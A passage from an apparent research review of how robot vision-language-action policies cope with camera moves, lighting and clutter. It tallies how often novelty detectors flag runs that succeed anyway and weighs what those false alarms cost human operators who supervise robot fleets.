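Here $\gamma$ rescales each of the embedding's 2,048 features and $\beta$ shifts it, with the same values for every image. Adding these roughly 4,000 numbers raised success from 48.5% to 87.1%. The policy could hardly have relearned its tasks with so few numbers, so it must have kept most of its skill when the camera moved.

A second version adjusted 4.7 million parameters inside the image encoder and reached 90.8%, about the same as the 90.3% reached by a conventional method that trained 467 million parameters across the policy. Neither small adjustment helped much with changes in lighting or background, where π0.5 already completed 96% of tasks. The drawback is that someone has to notice the camera has moved and then record a demonstration of each task.

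Another remedy is to train on many camera positions in advance. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded motions in altered simulated scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. These runs also varied lighting, backgrounds and other factors. Training on more than 20,000 of them raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% on the benchmark's camera changes.

However, the training viewpoints were only about 5° away from the test viewpoints. When Li and colleagues ran the same policy from another set of viewpoints, it completed 88.1% of tasks after small camera moves but only 42.1% after large ones. The adapted π0.5 completed 87.9% after large moves, but it had received a demonstration for the new viewpoint.

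Depth cameras offer a more direct solution. Two of the policies that Pumacay and colleagues tested combine several depth images into a 3D model of the scene before choosing a motion, and moving the camera affected them little. Building the model requires the software to know where each camera is. In the real-robot tests, Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated the front camera after moving it, which wouldn't happen if someone bumped it without noticing.

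MCF-Proto instead changes how the policy represents motion. Most policies output motions in fixed world coordinates, so approaching a mug in the same way requires different numbers depending on where the mug is. MCF-Proto uses the current observation to choose a local coordinate frame, then expresses the motion in that frame. Its largest gains were under changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose, but it still failed on about 30% of the tasks with a changed camera.

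The effect of a camera move also depends heavily on the task. In Li and colleagues' tests, the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT completed an average of about 50% of tasks from new viewpoints across LIBERO's four groups, but the rate was 90.0% in one group, 81.7% in another, and only 15.7% and 13.7% in the other two.

### Evidence from real homes and cluttered tables

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 policy in three homes that were not in the training data. The lighting, furniture and many of the objects were new to the policy. *π0.5* (2025) reports that the mobile robots put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets, and consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks.

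Physical Intelligence also trained models on data from different numbers of locations, from 3 to 104, and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. The company scored these tests by the share of steps completed, so the results don't convert directly into success rates.

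This is good evidence that a policy with varied training can work in an unfamiliar room. It is much weaker evidence about the hardest case, in which the cameras move relative to the arms, because all the cameras were mounted on the robots and kept roughly their usual positions.

Physical Intelligence's later model, described in *π0.7* (2026), follows varied instructions in unseen environments, including multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances. In October 2026, the company opened its latest models to outside developers, who upload their own data and fine-tune a copy (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). These developers care about how robust their copy is after fine-tuning. The LIBERO-Plus tests are closer to their situation than the home trials are, because the policies in those tests also had narrow final training.

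Policies that learn from a few dozen demonstrations can be far more fragile. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared three small policies on a two-armed robot, training each policy on the same 50 demonstrations per task. The tasks were to place an object in a container, wipe ink off a vase and pour beans. All three policies received 3D points from a depth sensor, with the table's points removed.

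| Policy | Normal scenes | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DMAT (Wang and colleagues' own) | 76 of 108 (70%) | 94 of 162 (58%) |
| DiTFlow3D | 52 of 108 (48%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| IDP3 | 43 of 108 (40%) | 9 of 162 (6%) |

An alarm triggered by clutter would nearly always have been correct for the bottom two policies, but false more often than not for DMAT. One possible reason is that IDP3 compresses the scene into a single summary, where stray objects can mix with the target, while DMAT keeps the features of each part of the scene separate. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation in clutter. They also tried new lighting and unfamiliar objects, but the three policies differed most clearly in clutter.

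### Is the robustness shallow?

A policy could score well under new lighting without understanding its task, and Fei and colleagues found signs of this. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When they changed the target from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in both the instruction and the success test, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still went for the alphabet soup. Success also dropped sharply when they moved the target object, which suggests the policies had partly memorised where objects would be.

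The policies still relied on the camera images, which they seem to use to guide a familiar motion towards a familiar place. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. Moving a camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 13.8%. Neither change would have affected a policy that replayed motions blindly.

Whether a policy has partly memorised its motions hardly matters for counting false alarms, as long as the task stays the same. If a partly memorised motion puts the soup in the basket under a new lamp, an alarm during that run is still false. But the policy may succeed less often if the soup has also moved to an unusual place, so a high success rate under new lighting can overstate how well the robot will do in a less orderly kitchen.

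The objection applies less to some of the evidence. In Xie and colleagues' test, the robot had to pick the named object from among several, and the experimenters shuffled the objects' positions between attempts. A policy that ignored its instruction or returned to a memorised spot would have done badly, but theirs succeeded in over 80% of attempts under new lights or against new backgrounds. Some newer policies also cope better when the arm starts in an unusual pose. In that condition, ΔWAM completes 96.2% of LIBERO-Plus tasks, while π0 completes only 6.0%.

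### Several changes at once

Real surroundings rarely change in only one way. A robot moved to another bench may face a new lamp, a new surface and new clutter together. If $s_0$ is the success rate with no change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rates with one change each, and the two changes act independently, the rate with both should be

$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A \, s_B}{s_0}$$

If two changes affect success independently, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time normally and 90% under either change alone should succeed about 85% of the time under both. Fei and colleagues tested for independence in an equivalent way on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts for each pair of changes, and found that success was consistently lower than independence predicts.

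By contrast, Xie and colleagues found that two changes together usually did about as much harm as the more harmful one alone. On their real robot, success was 52.8% with a new counter surface alone and 55.6% with a new background as well. In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs of changes had success rates within 6% of the rate for the more harmful change alone. The two studies used different policies and different strengths of change, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

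Larger combinations of changes clearly reduce success. Applying all of *THE COLOSSEUM*'s changes together cut success by at least 75%, although these included physical changes such as friction and weight. On RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate for π0 of 49% in clean scenes and 18% when clutter, lighting, background, table height and instruction wording all vary.

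### Which changes are usually harmless?

A new lamp, wall or tabletop is usually harmless on its own to recent large policies with a wrist camera. Moderate blur and a few stray objects are often harmless too, as long as the objects don't hide the target or block the arm. The evidence is strongest in simulation, but the trials in unseen homes are consistent with it.

Moving the scene camera often degrades the performance of even these policies, unless they are given the camera's new position, were trained on similar viewpoints, or have been given a demonstration from the new viewpoint.

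Any of these changes could impair a small policy trained on a few dozen demonstrations. The cluttered-table trials show that such a policy's tolerance depends on what varied in its training data and how it represents the scene. The changes could also impair a large policy if nobody has measured its robustness after its final training, since OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share their pretraining but differ by 80 points under new lighting.

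## How many runs flagged as unfamiliar succeed anyway?

Two 2026 studies tested policies under several kinds of visual change, scored the runs for novelty, and let them finish. About 37% to 49% of the runs their novelty detectors flagged succeeded. The share was roughly a quarter when the camera had moved and about half under new lighting, though only one study allows an estimate for lighting.

### One policy and one detector on 1,400 altered runs

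The most direct count comes from tests of VLA-Scope, the system Zhu and colleagues built around OpenVLA. Of 1,400 runs from altered starting scenes, 751 succeeded and 649 failed. The tests used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, a group of ten simulated tasks. For each task, Zhu and colleagues prepared 50 familiar scenes and 20 altered ones for each of seven kinds of change, which gave 500 familiar scenes and 1,400 altered ones in total. They took the kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus but drew their own samples, and chose the starting scenes without looking at how the runs turned out. Each run ended when the robot succeeded or had used up 220 actions.

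The detector is the classifier described earlier, which runs on each scene before the robot moves. Its detection rate ranged from 100% for a moved camera to 61% for a new object layout. The rate was 93.5% for a changed starting arm pose, 89% for image noise and 85% for a reworded instruction.

Failure rates also varied by type of change. The policy failed in 77.5% of runs with a moved camera and 27.5% of those with a new layout. Across the other five types, it failed in 439 of 1,000 runs.

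In total, the detector flagged 1,184 of the altered runs. Of the 216 that it did not flag, 45 failed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 580 | 604 | 1,184 |
| **Not flagged** | 171 | 45 | 216 |
| **Total** | 751 | 649 | 1,400 |

If the robot had halted at every flag, it would have stopped 580 of the 751 successful runs, or 77%. Alarm precision would have been 51%. About 46% of the altered runs failed, so halting at every flag would have been only about five percentage points more precise than halting altered runs at random.

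Flagged runs failed 51% of the time, compared with 21% for unflagged runs, but some of that gap comes from the mix of changes. The detector flagged all the camera runs, which mostly failed, and missed many of the layout runs, which mostly succeeded. Without the camera runs, 46% of flagged runs failed, compared with 41% of all runs across the other six types of change.

The detector flagged all 200 runs with camera changes, which are purely visual. These included all 45 successful runs, so the false-alarm rate was 100%. Precision was still 77.5% because the other 155 runs failed.

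The detector flagged all but 95 of the 600 runs with changes to backgrounds, lighting or image noise. If these runs failed at about the average rate for the five types of change that have a combined figure, around 337 succeeded. Even if all 95 unflagged runs were successes, the detector would have flagged about 72% of the successful runs, which is a rough lower bound. So counting only visual changes probably wouldn't make the result look much better.

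### How far the 77% carries over

The success rate depends on how severe the changes are. OpenVLA completed an average of 15.6% of tasks across LIBERO-Plus's seven types of change in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and 54% in Zhu and colleagues' runs. Under camera changes, it completed 0.8% and 22.5% respectively. Zhu and colleagues used only one group of tasks and selected their own changes, which presumably explains much of the difference. On Zhang and colleagues' harder set, an alarm on every altered run would have been correct about 84% of the time.

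The share of flagged runs that succeed also depends on the detector. Zhu and colleagues trained their classifier on nine other tasks with the same types of change, and it separated altered from familiar scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. They also tried an ordinary novelty detector, which used only familiar scenes for reference and measured how closely a new embedding resembled its nearest familiar neighbour. Its AUROC was 0.82.

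We can't tell from those two numbers how many successes the ordinary detector would have stopped. With a threshold that gave the same number of flags on familiar scenes, it would probably have flagged fewer altered runs, including fewer successful ones, but also missed more failures.

### Detectors that never saw the changes

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, tested detectors that had no examples of the changes. They trained three copies of SmolVLA, a VLA with 550 million parameters, and ran the policy on ten long LIBERO tasks under six types of change from LIBERO-Plus. Each combination of task and type had 30 runs, for a total of 1,800. They left out reworded instructions because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those runs, which gave too few successes to measure false alarms well.

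The two detectors were logpZO, the flow-model score from FAIL-Detect, and the version of random network distillation (RND) that Römer and colleagues proposed in 2025. Both learned from the same demonstrations as the policy. For each task, the researchers took the highest score from each of 20 successful runs in unaltered scenes and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. About 10% of successful runs in unaltered scenes should therefore raise an alarm.

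The rate was far higher in altered scenes. The table's last column is an estimate based on the success rate and logpZO's reported alarm rates in successful and failed runs.

| Change | Runs that succeeded | Successes with an alarm, logpZO | Successes with an alarm, RND | Share of logpZO's alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 60% | 73% | 71% | about 52% |
| Background | 55% | 67% | 67% | about 45% |
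| Image noise | 37% | 69% | 67% | about 29% |
| Camera | 34% | 68% | 78% | about 26% |
| Object layout | 64% | 50% | 57% | about 48% |
| Arm's starting pose | 39% | 51% | 54% | about 25% |

Out of every 100 runs under new lighting, about 60 succeed, and logpZO raises an alarm in 44 of those 60. It also raises an alarm in all 40 failures, so 44 of its 84 alarms (52%) are false.

Averaged over the six types, logpZO raised an alarm in 63% of successful runs and RND in 65%, more than six times the target rate. Each also caught about 99% of failures, but this is weak evidence that they can tell failures from successes, because both raised alarms in most runs of either kind. About 37% of logpZO's alarms were false.

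The four visual changes produced more false alarms than the two physical ones. LogpZO raised false alarms in 67% to 73% of successful runs when the lighting, background, image quality or camera changed, but in about half when the layout or starting pose changed. We would expect this if the detectors respond to how much of the image has changed.

Poor calibration is another possible explanation, but results from Push-T, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block into place, are some evidence against it. The researchers changed nothing between calibration and testing on Push-T, and the same two detectors raised alarms in 13% and 14% of successful runs, fairly close to the 10% target. However, Push-T used a much smaller policy, so a fresh set of unaltered LIBERO runs would be a better control.

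The timing of the alarms also suggests that logpZO was reacting to the scene. In the failed runs that it caught, its alarm came on average after 10% of the longest run's duration when the background was new, and after 17% when the lighting was new. A detector that reacts to a new background or new lighting will raise an alarm near the start whether or not the robot is about to make a mistake, although some policies may already be failing that early.

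### Fruit on a real table

Römer and colleagues also tested SmolVLA on a real arm. The tasks were to put a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on three others, and place a Lego brick in a drawer and close it. The policy learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. For the test, they added background objects that were not in the demonstrations, such as fruit or a pan. The robot succeeded in 85 of 152 runs.

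LogpZO raised an alarm in 51% of the successful runs and caught 90% of the failures. For RND, the rates were 60% and 98%. These imply that somewhat over 40% of each detector's alarms were false, close to the simulated result for new backgrounds.

These rates are less certain than the simulated ones because the thresholds came from only ten successful runs per task. The researchers repeated the calibration with three different sets of ten. On the stacking task, logpZO's average false-alarm rate was 64%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the three sets. The rates also varied by task, and on the drawer task logpZO raised an alarm in only 31% of successful runs.

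The real-robot evidence also lacks the same policy's success rate on the same tasks without the added fruit, so we don't know whether the fruit caused any of the 67 failures. Some alarms counted as correct may be correct only by coincidence.

The problem also occurs outside VLAs. In 2021, Farid and colleagues compared detectors on a simulated drone that chose its path from depth images. Two standard detectors, which used the strength of the policy's output scores, did about as well as the researchers' own method when the change made flying harder. But the standard detectors also went off after changes that did not affect performance. Farid and colleagues' method avoided this by comparing the drone's results with a bound on its expected performance. But it needs results from several finished runs, so it can show that a new room is harder but can't be used to decide whether to stop the current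 flight.

### Watching the run before raising an alarm

Zhu and colleagues don't propose halting at the first flag. In VLA-Scope, a flag turns on a second stage, which estimates the risk of failure as the robot works. It uses three kinds of information:

- the type of change that a classifier thinks is present, such as new lighting;
- 14 statistics of the commands so far, including how large the movements are, how much they differ from one command to the next and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing;
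- OpenVLA's internal state, averaged from the tenth action onwards and compressed to 32 numbers.

A logistic regression combines these into a risk between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues trained it on the final outcomes of altered runs from nine tasks and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each task. They tested it on all 1,400 altered runs, whether or not the first stage had flagged them.

The prediction improved as the runs went on. Its AUROC was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60. All the runs were still in progress at those points, so easy cases dropping out can't explain the rise.

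With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the second stage interrupts far fewer successful runs than the novelty flag, but only if it waits:

| Rule for stopping the robot | Failures caught | Successes stopped | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty flag on the first image | 604 of 649 (93%) | 580 of 751 (77%) | 51% |
| Risk reaches 0.5 at any point from action 10 to 60 | 542 of 649 (84%) | 381 of 751 (51%) | 59% |
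| Risk is at least 0.5 at action 60 | 459 of 649 (71%) | 94 of 751 (13%) | 83% |

The bottom two rows use the same predictor on the same runs. Most of the difference comes from the first score, at action 10, when the risk was at or above 0.5 in 36% of the runs that later succeeded. Those runs make up about 271 of the 381 in the middle row. Many of their scores had fallen below the threshold by action 60, but a robot that halts at the first alarm would have stopped at action 10.

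Waiting also leaves less time to intervene. Among the successful runs, 598 were still going after 90 actions and 226 after 120, so a typical success took between 90 and 120 actions. A decision at action 60 therefore comes at least halfway through a typical successful run. That may be soon enough if the robot is about to miss a bowl, but it is too late if the robot has already knocked one off the table.

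The type of change alone predicted failure modestly, with an AUROC of 0.67. The commands alone reached 0.78, and adding the type raised this to 0.79. Most of the further improvement, to 0.85, came from OpenVLA's internal state. Once the robot had been moving for a while, information about whether the lighting or background was new did little to improve the prediction.

Two runs show why the errors are hard to remove. Under new lighting, the robot paused briefly during its grasp, and the risk at action 60 was 52%. It then secured the object and finished the task at action 103. With a new background, the robot made small movements and nothing looked wrong at action 60, when the risk was 42%. It then barely moved for about 110 actions and ran out of time.

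Using the novelty flag to decide which runs to watch also leaves some failures unwatched. The 45 failures without a flag, 7% of the total, would get no risk score. Most ordinary failures in familiar scenes would go unwatched too, since the first stage flagged only 6.2% of familiar scenes. The second stage also needs failed runs to learn from, which are difficult to collect on a real robot.

### A black rectangle and a colour shift

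A third study shows how much a novelty alarm's value can depend on the particular visual change. Mahato and Ren altered only the image that OpenVLA received, leaving the simulated scene and the test for success unchanged. They ran 20 attempts at each of five of the long LIBERO tasks and started every condition from the same saved scenes.

Success fell from 57 runs in 100 to 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. None of the 100 runs failed when the red, green and blue channels were rescaled. The tests did not include a novelty detector, but one that flagged every altered image would have had a precision of 83% with the rectangle and zero with the colour shift.

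The colour result is hard to accept at face value. All 100 runs with rescaled colours succeeded, while 43 of the 100 unaltered runs failed on the same tasks from the same starting points. Rescaling the colours should not improve a policy, and luck can't explain the gap, because a policy with a true success rate of 57% would almost never succeed 100 times in a row. Mahato and Ren's appendix doesn't explain the gap either. They may have made an error in running or recording one of the two conditions.

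The colour runs are therefore weak evidence that colour shifts are harmless. The size of the drop from the black rectangle is also uncertain, because it is measured against the same unaltered runs. If the policy's true success rate in unaltered scenes is close to 100%, the rectangle lowered it by more than the reported 40 points.

Mahato and Ren's own monitor, the classifier of OpenVLA's activations described earlier, predicts failure rather than novelty. In failed runs under the black rectangle, it separated the steps just before the failure from much earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.97. When they shifted the image sideways instead, as if the camera had shaken, and didn't retrain the monitor, the AUROC fell to 0.69. Both figures come only from failed runs, so they don't measure whether the monitor can identify runs that will succeed.

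In unaltered scenes, its 3.3 warnings per run took up only 2.6% of steps because each warning lasted three steps and the average run, by our calculation from these figures, lasted about 380.

Not all of those warnings were false, since 43 of the unaltered runs failed. Mahato and Ren also set the threshold on the same runs in which they counted the warnings. The robot did nothing while a warning was active, which may have changed what happened next. Mahato and Ren describe the count as a calibration check rather than an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

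They also ended each run at its first warning. With the black rectangle, the monitor gave 0.91 warnings per run, so about 91 of 100 runs ended early. Without intervention, only 83 had failed. If the runs otherwise repeated exactly, the monitor must have stopped at least 8 of the 17 that would have succeeded, even though it was trained to recognise approaching failure on the same type of change as in the test.

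### Stronger policies

The policies in these experiments are far from the most robust available. SmolVLA succeeded in 60% of its runs under new lighting, and OpenVLA in 54% of its altered runs overall, while several newer policies complete about 95% of LIBERO-Plus tasks under new lighting. If $s$ is the policy's success rate, $f$ the share of successes with an alarm and $t$ the share of failures with one, the share of alarms that are false is

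$$\frac{s f}{s f + (1-s)\,t}$$

Under new lighting, logpZO has $f = 0.73$ and $t = 1$. At a 60% success rate, 52% of its alarms are false, as the table shows. If the success rate were 95%, the same $f$ and $t$ would make about 93% of alarms false. The 93% is a projection, because a different policy has different embeddings and the detector might react to them less.

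## What do these false alarms cost in halts and requests for help?

The number of halts and requests for help depends on the detector, how often the surroundings change and how well the policy performs when they do. In a plausible mix of familiar and changed scenes, a robot that stopped at every novelty flag would halt in about 30% of its runs. More than half of those halts would be needless, and with a more robust policy, about nine in ten would be.

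### From flag rates to halts

Let $q$ be the share of runs in visually changed scenes. A detector flags a share $a_c$ of the changed runs and $a_f$ of the familiar ones. Among the flagged runs, a share $r_c$ of the changed ones and $r_f$ of the familiar ones would fail if left alone. Alarm precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q\,a_c\,r_c + (1-q)\,a_f\,r_f}{q\,a_c + (1-q)\,a_f}$$

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, 300 in changed scenes and 700 in familiar ones. Zhu and colleagues' classifier flagged 84.6% of changed scenes, averaged over their seven kinds of change, and 6.2% of familiar ones. At those rates, the robot halts in about 254 changed runs and 43 familiar runs, or 297 in total. Assume also that 5% of familiar runs fail. The table compares a policy that fails in 51% of flagged changed runs, as OpenVLA did in those tests, with a sturdier one that fails in 10%.

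| | 51% fail | 10% fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Halts** | 297 | 297 |
| **Halts in runs that would have failed** | 132 | 28 |
| **Needless halts** | 165 (56%) | 269 (91%) |
| **Failures without a halt** | 56 | 37 |

With the more robust policy, the robot stops 297 times and still misses more failures than it catches, because most of the remaining failures happen in familiar scenes.

This calculation assumes that flagged and unflagged runs within each group are equally likely to fail. That is only roughly true, since flags appeared in 93% of the failed changed runs and 77% of the successful ones in the OpenVLA tests. Using those two rates for the sturdier policy lowers the needless share only from 91% to 89%.

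The results also depend on how many runs take place in changed scenes. If only 50 of the 1,000 runs do, the robot halts about 101 times. But with the weaker policy, the share of halts that are needless rises from 56% to 76%, because most halts now come from the detector's ordinary errors in familiar scenes.

If a run takes two minutes and each halt takes one minute of an operator's time, an operator who did nothing else could keep up with fewer than eight robots. Without the needless halts, the same operator could serve about 16 robots running the weaker policy or over 70 running the sturdier one. Real operators would manage fewer because requests sometimes arrive at the same time.

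These figures are also based on at most one halt per run, because the classifier uses only the first image. A detector that scores every frame could halt the same run repeatedly. For example, if a new lamp caused the first alarm, it could trigger another because it will still be on when the operator hands back control.

### When alarms really stop the robot

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* tested a detector whose alarms interrupted two real robots. The detector measured the distance between the embedding of each wrist-camera image and its nearest neighbour among images of normal runs. On 467 labelled frames from one of the tasks, it caught 82.3% of the anomalous frames, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct.

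Those percentages imply about 28 false alarms in 371 normal frames, or 7.5%. If false alarms were independent, a run with 30 normal frames would have a 90% chance of at least one. In practice they cluster, so the chance is lower, but a small error rate per frame can still interrupt many runs.

One robot had to reach a door handle and the other had to put a toy apple in a bowl. The experimenters deliberately disturbed the runs, for example by holding a hand in front of the camera or covering the bowl. The table shows how often the robot tried each stage of its response to an alarm, and how often the run then succeeded.

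| Response | Door handle, 20 runs | Apple in bowl, 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 attempts, 3 successes | 37 attempts, 3 successes |
| Small shift | 45 attempts, 3 successes | 31 attempts, 2 successes |
| Reset | 42 attempts, 9 successes | 29 attempts, 7 successes |

The robot at the door paused more than twice per run, and pausing rarely solved the problem. The paper attributes the large number of attempts partly to false detections, especially on frames blurred by the arm's own motion, but doesn't count them. The responses were still worthwhile at the door, where success rose from 0 to 15 runs in 20. With the apple, success rose from 12 to 15 runs in 25, which could be chance.

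The experiments did not include a harmless change that stayed in place, such as a new lamp. A pause helps when a hand is about to move away, but a new lamp would still be unfamiliar afterwards. The small shift is meant to clear false alarms by giving the detector a slightly different view, but this also seems unlikely to help if the whole scene looks unfamiliar. Recovery attempts count towards the run's time limit, so a persistent false alarm could use up the time and turn a success into a failure.

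### A queue of robots asking for help

False alarms matter more when several robots share an operator. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a robot that detects a problem joins a queue, and the next free operator takes the earliest request. They warn that frequent false alarms would heavily reduce such a system's throughput.

The paper that introduced the FLOAT detector compared it with a plain novelty detector on two real tasks, hanging a mug on a holder and pouring marbles into a bowl. The novelty detector measures the average distance from the current embedding to its 50 nearest neighbours in the demonstrations. FLOAT compares the whole run so far with each complete demonstration.

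| | Successes with an alarm, mug | Successes with an alarm, marbles | Failures caught, mug | Failures caught, marbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 68% | 57% | 71% | 87% |
| FLOAT | 18% | 9% | 78% | 98% |

The nearest-neighbour detector raised alarms at only 6% to 7% of the steps that didn't warrant one, yet it interrupted more than half of the successful runs. Yu and colleagues suggest that it reacts to brief unfamiliarity, while FLOAT responds to a sustained departure from the demonstrations. The comparison did not deliberately vary the lighting or background. A new lamp would also cause a sustained departure, so FLOAT's advantage here doesn't show that it would avoid false alarms after such a change.

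Over three rounds of deployment and retraining, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system that needs someone to watch it full time. The policy improved during those rounds, so the fall doesn't measure how many false alarms the system avoided.

Another of their experiments came closer to answering the question. Three robots folded towels at the same time in three scenes with different distracting objects. The results include success rates and the time people spent intervening, but not how many requests for help in each scene were needless.

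### Asking because of novelty or because of risk

ARMADA is a form of robot-gated imitation learning, in which the robot decides when to hand over control and later trains on what the person did. A needless request in such a system still has some value because it adds a demonstration, possibly one under the new lamp.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), an early version of the idea, treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. It trains several networks on the same task and uses disagreement among their proposed actions as a measure of doubt. The learner may act only if doubt is low and its action is close to the expert's. Menda and colleagues reason that experts avoid dangerous situations, so an unfamiliar state is more likely to be near one. This makes sense for a robot drifting towards a wall, but a new lamp can make a state unfamiliar without making it more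 dangerous. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot. They did not try to minimise queries to the expert, so we can learn little from their results about the expert's workload.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, separated novelty from risk. Novelty is again disagreement among policies. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting for less. The robot asks for help if either is too high. They define the burden on the supervisor as

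$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the expected number of handovers per run, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the person and back, and $I$ is the expected number of actions the person takes per handover. Even if the person looks at the scene and does nothing, a false alarm still costs $L$.

The two triggers were tested on a simulated task in which the robot threads a ring over a peg. The request counts cover only successful runs.

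| Triggers | Requests per run | Success with help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 1.35 | 20 of 20 | 73 of 100 |
| Risk only | 0.33 | 12 of 20 | 49 of 100 |
| Novelty only | 1.39 | 18 of 20 | 49 of 100 |

Dropping the novelty trigger cut requests for help by about three quarters, but the robot then failed in 8 of 20 runs even with help available. This is evidence against simply switching novelty alarms off. It isn't evidence about lamps, though, because these policies received joint angles and the ring's position instead of images. The three versions had also trained on different corrections, so they differed in more than their alarms.

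The first row also allows a rough estimate of needless requests. The average of 1.35 and its reported spread imply that at least 16 of the 20 runs included a request. In a separate set of runs, the same policy succeeded alone 73% of the time. If both samples are typical, the system asked for help in roughly 70% or more of the runs that would have succeeded anyway. Requests were rarer on a real robot that routed a cable using camera images, with about 6 in 15 runs, and the policy failed in 3 of 15 without help.

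Liu and colleagues' system, Sirius-Fleet, also combines two triggers, a novelty score and a classifier trained on the moments before people stepped in. An alarm prompts a person to watch and decide whether to take over, so a false alarm may require only a look. The novelty threshold loosens as people intervene less, ranging from about the 78th to the 94th percentile of the distances in reference data. At its tightest, it would flag around a fifth of familiar observations.

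Liu and colleagues report that detectors with fixed thresholds led to too many interventions on some tasks or to worse performance in their simulated comparison. They also saw pixel changes cause false alarms in a reconstruction-error detector, but only in an example run, and they give no count.

They also compared the alarms with the moments when a human supervisor chose to intervene. With novelty alone, agreement ranged from 11% for turning off a tap to 85% for placing a mug in a coffee machine. Adding the failure classifier raised agreement on all five tasks, to between 45% and 99%. The agreement score seems to rise when alarms cover more of the supervisor's interventions, so it doesn't show how many extra alarms the system raised.

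None of these studies isolates the help requests caused by visual change alone. To do that, a study would have to run the same policy with and without a new lamp and leave some of its requests unanswered.

### What frequent interruptions do to people

Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. SafeDAgger, one of the methods they compared, asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the person's. LazyDAgger, a variant, keeps the person in control for longer after each takeover.

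| Method | Requests | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who received fewer requests got more done on both jobs. But LazyDAgger made only about two more requests than ThriftyDAgger and still did much worse, so the timing of requests or the quality of the policies must matter too.

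In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking its object detections, in ten-minute sessions. In one condition, simple rules raised an alert if the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. In another, a learned rule raised alerts based partly on whether help was likely to be useful.

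| | No alerts | Simple rules | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The simple rules produced roughly nine alerts per session that led to no useful help, compared with four for the learned rule. But workload was highest with no alerts, when people had to keep checking the robot themselves, so an alarm that is wrong half the time can be better than none. The differences in trust between conditions were too small to be conclusive. The robot was navigating rather than handling objects, and neither the simple rules nor the learned one used visual novelty.

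A greater danger is that people stop responding, a problem hospitals have the most experience with. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically unimportant, and describes staff silencing, disabling or ignoring them. A review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects, including ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient getting worse. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with default alarm limits and 15 with limits adjusted to the patient. The group with adjusted limits had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them.

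People in other jobs don't always respond this way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 warnings that aircraft might come too close to each other. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. The controllers had often acted before the alert. For driving, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed warnings and others in which they made little difference.

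An operator who answers a queue of robots is probably more like the nurse than the controller. The controller is already following the traffic and can judge an alert against it, whereas a robot's alarm is meant to let the operator look elsewhere. No study here tests that comparison directly.

### When is a halt worth its cost?

Designers accept many false alarms because a missed failure can do far more harm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which a system raises an alarm at the slightest deviation from normal. A study of cockpit warnings, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), supports a moderate version of this approach. Systems prone to misses appeared harmful, and a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance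 on a second task. In the door-handle experiment too, most of the remaining failures came from missed detections that ended in collisions.

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on the probability of failure $p$, the damage $D$ that a failure would cause, and the cost $c$ of halting. If halting prevents the damage, the robot should halt when

$$p\,D > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{c}{D}$$

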